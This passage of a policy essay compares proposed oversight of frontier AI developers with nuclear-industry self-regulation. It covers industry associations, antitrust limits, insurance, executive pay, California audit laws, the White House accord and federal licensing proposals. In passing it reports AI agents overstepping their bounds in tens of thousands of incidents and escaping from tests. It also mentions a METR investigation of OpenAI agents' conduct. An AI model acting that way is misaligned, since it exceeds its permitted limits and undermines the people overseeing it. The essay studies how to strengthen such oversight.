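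A contract could let an assessor write to that committee whenever managers ignored a serious finding. This would require no new law, no common grade and no cooperation between competitors. It would also address a concern that Apollo Research raised before its pilot began. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. The directors might still side with the managers.

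### What could an association withhold?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body that would do more than the Forum. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for American brokers. As of December 2026, the new body does not appear to have started work.

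The proposed body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this. FINRA can bar a broker from the business because the law requires brokers to belong, but a voluntary association can only withdraw the benefits it provides.

| Benefit | Could the association withhold it? | What a developer would lose |
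|---|---|---|
| Reports of jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Yes, the Forum already limits them to members | It would learn of some flaws later than its rivals |
| Intelligence about attackers | Yes | Some warning, though security firms sell similar information |
| Reports of accidents, such as escapes from tests | Yes, if members agreed to file them | Possibly a lot, since each company sees only its own |
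| Test methods | Only if members kept them secret | Little, because outside evaluators work for several companies |
| Certified auditors | Perhaps | Little, unless customers or governments demanded certification |

None of this compares with what a utility would risk by leaving INPO. A developer has no equivalent of a NEIL policy to lose, and xAI has trained frontier models without belonging to the Forum. Accident reports could become the most valuable item on the list if companies filed them honestly. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents overstepped their bounds, so there would be plenty to learn from.

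Withholding safety information also has the same drawback as expelling a nuclear operator. A developer that was not told about a flaw would take longer to fix it, and criminals could use its model to harm people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The developer would know that an association that cared about safety would want to warn it anyway.

Several important developers may stay outside in any case. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to face the new body's first assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The Forum's six members are all American, so it has no leverage over Chinese developers. President Trump rejects calls for a slowdown partly because he thinks it would let China get ahead. INPO never had to worry about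 careful utilities losing customers to foreign competitors.

### Antitrust limits on joint sanctions

Competitors who jointly punish another company in their industry also risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include agreements to produce less, for example by all holding back their next models, and group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular company.

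InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that coordination among the big developers could count as restricting output. Good intentions might not be a valid defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

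The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), ruling that a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply shop was not automatically illegal. It might be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed in order to compete. An AI association could probably expel a developer safely if membership were worth little, but the developer wouldn't mind much. If membership were essential, developers would fear expulsion, but an expelled developer would have a much better case in court.

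The companies disagree about whether they need legal protection to coordinate on safety. Amodei wants a narrow exemption, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks it unnecessary. They may have different activities in mind. Members of the Forum already exchange reports of jailbreaks under terms that their lawyers helped to write, but a joint promise to delay new models would be much riskier. Frontier Model Forum (2026) called in May for clearer legal protections even for sharing information.

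An antitrust exemption may be hard to get. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for one while lobbying for new regulations. He worries that the leading companies would use it to keep others out, and Gomez makes the same complaint. Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervised self-regulator so that the companies could enforce common rules without antitrust liability.

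Without such a law, the association would face less legal risk if its own staff graded the companies and each member then decided separately what to do. It could publish its criteria in advance, admit any developer that met them, and give a company a hearing before suspending it. A private session of chief executives would need a narrow agenda and probably a lawyer present, which would make it harder to speak frankly.

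## Could insurance, pay and regulators back a review of AI developers?

After an AI developer gets a bad review, its insurer could raise its premium, its board could cut bonuses, and a government could delay its next model. None of them would run the antitrust risk that rivals face when they punish one another. All three kinds of institution have helped INPO. For AI developers, insurance and pay have had little effect so far, while lawmakers have produced many plans and a few binding rules.

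### What insurers will cover

Insurers wrote most ordinary business policies before AI was a serious source of claims, and some now want to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had already asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urged governments to approve or reject such requests quickly.

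Specialist AI insurance does exist. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold policies since 2018 that pay out when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. AI Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance alongside the audit, which is AI's closest equivalent to NEIL's use of INPO ratings. But these policies mostly suit companies that sell or use a particular AI product, whereas a frontier developer could face claims from millions of users and from people who never used its model.

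The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to pay claims. AI developers do not appear to have set up a mutual insurer like NEIL, and no American law appears to require them to insure against the harm their models could do.

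### Trout's argument from nuclear insurance

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Cristian Trout proposed a law that would make AI developers liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Roughly as in nuclear liability law, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and only the developer would be liable, up to a fixed limit.

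Developers would also have to buy insurance. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so without insurance it has little financial reason to worry about larger losses. An insurer that expected to pay would study the risk, inspect the company and advise it on prevention. It might also lobby for stricter rules, since these would reduce its claims. Trout did not think insurance could replace regulation. He has since joined AI Underwriting Company, so he now has a commercial interest in such insurance.

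The first difficulty is that AI developers have no duty to insure. NEIL can put real pressure on utilities because federal rules require them to have property insurance or something equivalent. An AI developer that disliked its insurer's demands could go without insurance.

Insurers also have very little history of AI losses to set prices from. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from either, and relied on engineering models and inspections. But engineers can measure how often a pump fails, whereas Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. They add that a certificate means little for a system that keeps changing after it is issued.

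Thomas makes a similar point about insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers took decades to make their customers safer, and did so mainly by requiring old remedies such as prompt software updates. He concludes that insurance can discourage the worst practices but is poor at finding the best ones. Discouraging the worst would still be useful, since a developer that lets its agents escape from a test may well have neglected something basic.

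The third problem is that many AI losses could happen at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover and each has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average payout is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs far more capital and will charge higher premiums or refuse to sell the cover.

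Nuclear insurers limited what they would pay for very large losses to $500 million, which Thomas notes is less than the cover on a single airliner. In a second 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. The fee could reward care even where no private insurer would offer a policy, provided the experts were right about which developers were dangerous.

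### How large a premium difference would matter?

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and its insurer charges a yearly premium of 5 percent of the cover, which rises by a quarter after a bad review. These figures are all assumptions. The last column shows how long the developer takes to earn the extra premium in revenue.

| Cover | Normal premium | Extra after a bad review | Equivalent in sales |
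|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $15 million | $3.75 million | 40 minutes |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $12.5 million | About 2 hours |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $125 million | 22 hours |
| $46 billion | $2.3 billion | $575 million | About 4 days |

A company might remedy a bad review by delaying a new model. If the model would have raised sales by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost the company about $577 million in revenue. For the surcharge to match that loss, the company would need about $46 billion of cover, nearly three times what the entire American nuclear industry can provide for one accident. If the insurer charged four times as much, the company would need about $12 billion of cover, still far more than anyone is known to have sold to an AI developer.

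An insurance discount for good reviews would probably change very little at a large AI developer, as seems true of the big nuclear fleets. It could matter much more to a small company selling AI agents to hospitals or banks if those customers refused to buy from anyone without insurance.

Refusing to insure a large developer could also put pressure on it, but only if it needed the insurance for something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require frontier developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A developer that no insurer would accept could then lose government contracts, which might be worth far more than any surcharge.

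A mutual insurer might create a stronger incentive because it can call on all its members to pay for one member's loss. If six developers, each with $50 billion in annual revenue, agreed to share losses equally, a $10 billion claim against one would cost each of them about $1.7 billion, or 3.3 percent of a year's revenue. That would give them good reason to inspect one another before such a claim arose. But they would also have to pay for a direct competitor's worst mistake, which is probably why no developer has proposed the arrangement.

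### Bonuses tied to safety

No frontier developer is widely known to tie bonuses to an outside reviewer's judgement of its models. Microsoft, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, comes closest, though its scheme concerns ordinary computer security. In 2024 a federal review board blamed the company's security failures for a break-in to American officials' email. Microsoft then said that a third of the individual-performance part of its senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work.

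An outside body's criticism prompted the change, but a committee of Microsoft's own directors judges the executives' performance. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5.2 million, roughly half the amount the formula would have produced. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

Share awards would weaken a safety bonus at most AI developers. Suppose an executive owns $50 million of the company's shares and could lose a $200,000 bonus for a poor safety review. If releasing a model early raised the share price by 1 percent, the executive would gain $500,000. A board that wanted the review to influence executives would have to tie share awards to it, for example by delaying part of an award until the company had fixed the problems the reviewers found.

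The review would also have to produce a result that a pay committee could use. If the review gave no grade, the committee could still use a simpler test, such as whether managers had dealt with each serious finding by the agreed date. Penalizing executives merely because an evaluator had found a problem would give them a reason to keep evaluators away from problems, and this test would avoid that.

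As a listed company, Anthropic now has to disclose its top executives' pay, so outsiders will be able to see whether its directors tie that pay to review results.

### California's two audit laws

Utilities worry about losing accreditation because they usually rely on it to show that they meet a binding federal training rule. California has started to build a similar system for AI, beginning with the reviewers.

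Sources disagree about whether Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), one of its two main laws, passed. The legislature's record, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), shows that the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 and that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed.

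The proposal to give developers generous protection from lawsuits failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified it. Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. In the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

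SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

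The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for ten years, and the state can remove them from the registry if they break the rules.

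These independence rules could make it hard to copy INPO's use of visiting peers. An engineer on loan from Google has an obvious interest in how OpenAI does, and a California auditor that borrowed staff from rival developers might lose its registration. The auditor could perhaps use retired engineers, or people from companies that do not build frontier models.

Newsom brought the timetable forward nine days after signing the statute. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statute's deadline, and to establish the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

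Neither law gives developers a new safety standard to meet. An older law, SB 53, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, which each company designs for itself, and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to choose their safety practices while letting government check their claims. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer kept its commitments even if those commitments were inadequate.

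California in late 2026 is in much the same position as the NRC before its 1993 training rule, when the agency could encourage accreditation but had no binding standard to back it up.

### The November recommendations

The state's own advisers now want to go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), besides minimum standards and emergency shutdowns, they want independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and a power to limit how AI is used to design more powerful AI.

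Licensed verifiers would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is stricter than the nuclear arrangement, in which the NRC may read INPO's evaluation reports but not keep copies. Developers would find it harder to ignore a serious finding, but employees might also be more careful about what they tell a verifier. INPO gives this reason for keeping its own reports confidential.

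CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists proposals to shorten the deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The whistleblower change could be one of the most useful on the list, because the people who told the NRC about the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom were apparently engineers on contract from General Electric.

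None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers, the parts that would let the state act on its own. He did not mention mandatory audits in the statement CalMatters quoted.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

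Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of directors that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The last of these is the most promising. More than three years after INPO first warned Philadelphia Electric, the chief executive still would not act, and INPO's president had to write to the company's directors. Under the accord, an evaluator's report should reach directors routinely. But the company picks the evaluator and its managers control what the evaluator sees, so they could keep the worst problems out of the report.

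Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both comply while their evaluators examined entirely different things. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually fix this.

The signatories also differ from the members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the two sets of commitments do not yet cover the same companies. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum, but their leaders attended without signing. xAI and Nvidia signed but are not among the Forum's six members.

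A company that broke its promises under the accord would mainly risk embarrassment. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and might argue that a public promise of independent audits was deceptive if the audits never happened. Enforcing the one-page accord this way would be slow and uncertain, especially since it doesn't define an adequate audit.

### Who should choose the referee?

The case for private reviewers is that governments know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and cannot easily match the salaries those companies pay. A private body can hire specialists and change its tests quickly when the technology changes. The NRC gets a similar benefit from accreditation.

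The main objection is that developers would choose and pay the reviewers. AI Frontiers argues that this gives a verifier a financial reason to be lenient with its client. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged fees to the companies whose bonds they rated.

Even non-profits already show signs of the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR still published an unflattering account of what OpenAI's agents had done. But an investigator that depends on the company for tools may find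 the next investigation harder if the company is less generous.

Letting developers choose their auditors can make audits less reliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 20 percent chance of passing any one audit because the auditor misses the problem. If it can try five auditors and publish only the best result, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If they all use similar tests, the chance is lower.

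Utilities also pay for their own inspections, yet INPO has given some of them terrible grades. One reason is that a utility with a bad grade can't switch to a friendlier inspector. Letting AI developers choose their auditors may therefore be a bigger problem than having them pay for the audits, and it is easier to fix. The California advisers suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

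*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal is based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron.

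The same paper sets out four levels of assurance to distinguish thorough audits from superficial ones. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. At level two, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the whole company. At level four, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at levels three and four. A regulator that accepted a level-one audit as proof of safety would be relying mostly on the developer's own account.

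AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. That is an advantage over an auditor that risks only its reputation, but it weakens when the possible damage is much larger than the policy limit. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the insurer pays at most $500 million. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million a year, and everyone else's is $495 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on preventing the disaster, even if $50 million would prevent it.

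Insurers also compete for customers. A developer could look for an insurer that asked fewer questions, unless the insurers formed a single pool as the nuclear insurers did.

### Federal licences and a FINRA for AI

Several proposals would give private reviewers federal authority. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill would make something like California's voluntary scheme mandatory. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

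Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, would have the government inspect first and share the work later. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, federal standards would apply to companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examinations would move through three phases:

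1. Government examiners do all of them.
2. The government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine each area of risk.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

The third phase deals directly with shopping for auditors. In the earlier example, a developer that could choose among five verifiers had a 67 percent chance of finding one that missed its problem. If the developer also had to satisfy an assigned verifier with a 20 percent chance of missing the problem, its chance of passing both checks would be about 13 percent.

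ARI would also have the government permanently conduct some examinations itself, much as the NRC still tests control room operators, so that officials could judge the quality of the private verifiers. ARI would never let a private body decide whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. This is sensible, though it depends on the government hiring enough examiners.

The other popular template is FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which the industry funds and the SEC supervises. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. Under his proposal, Nguyen and colleagues report, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that the Treasury secretary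 had helped to develop.

FINRA combines powers that the nuclear industry divides between INPO and the NRC. According to Thomas, it has a budget of $1.3 billion, writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Thomas proposes that Congress create an agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum as the SEC supervises FINRA. The agency would have the final say over the Forum's rules and punishments, and could suspend a model that a company released without completing the required tests.

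This could stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones, which is the problem that worries Thomas most. If every developer has to finish the same tests, none gains by skipping them. But FINRA has thousands of members, and Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen, each with great political influence. A regulator can easily expel one small stockbroker, but a large AI company would know that suspending its main product, which millions of people use every day, would be far harder.

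Limited access is another weakness. FINRA can demand its members' records, while AI evaluators mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that a developer can't withdraw either after an unwelcome finding. The group would also keep industry money out of the process of defining what counts as safe.

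### What binds a developer in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What a developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Helpful evidence in a lawsuit |
| California's AB 1405 | Law, binding on auditors | The use of an auditor that isn't registered |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law, allowing up to five approved verifiers | Some help in court |
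| White House accord | Voluntary | Reputation |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | The right to keep running a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The choice of going without a licensed audit |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | The right to develop or use a model, in an emergency |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Eventually, the right to release a model in the United States |

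The strong penalties have only been proposed. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes, so the fines would be trivial unless the state could prove a great many violations. A shutdown order would cost a company far more, as it did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the fine was tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown.
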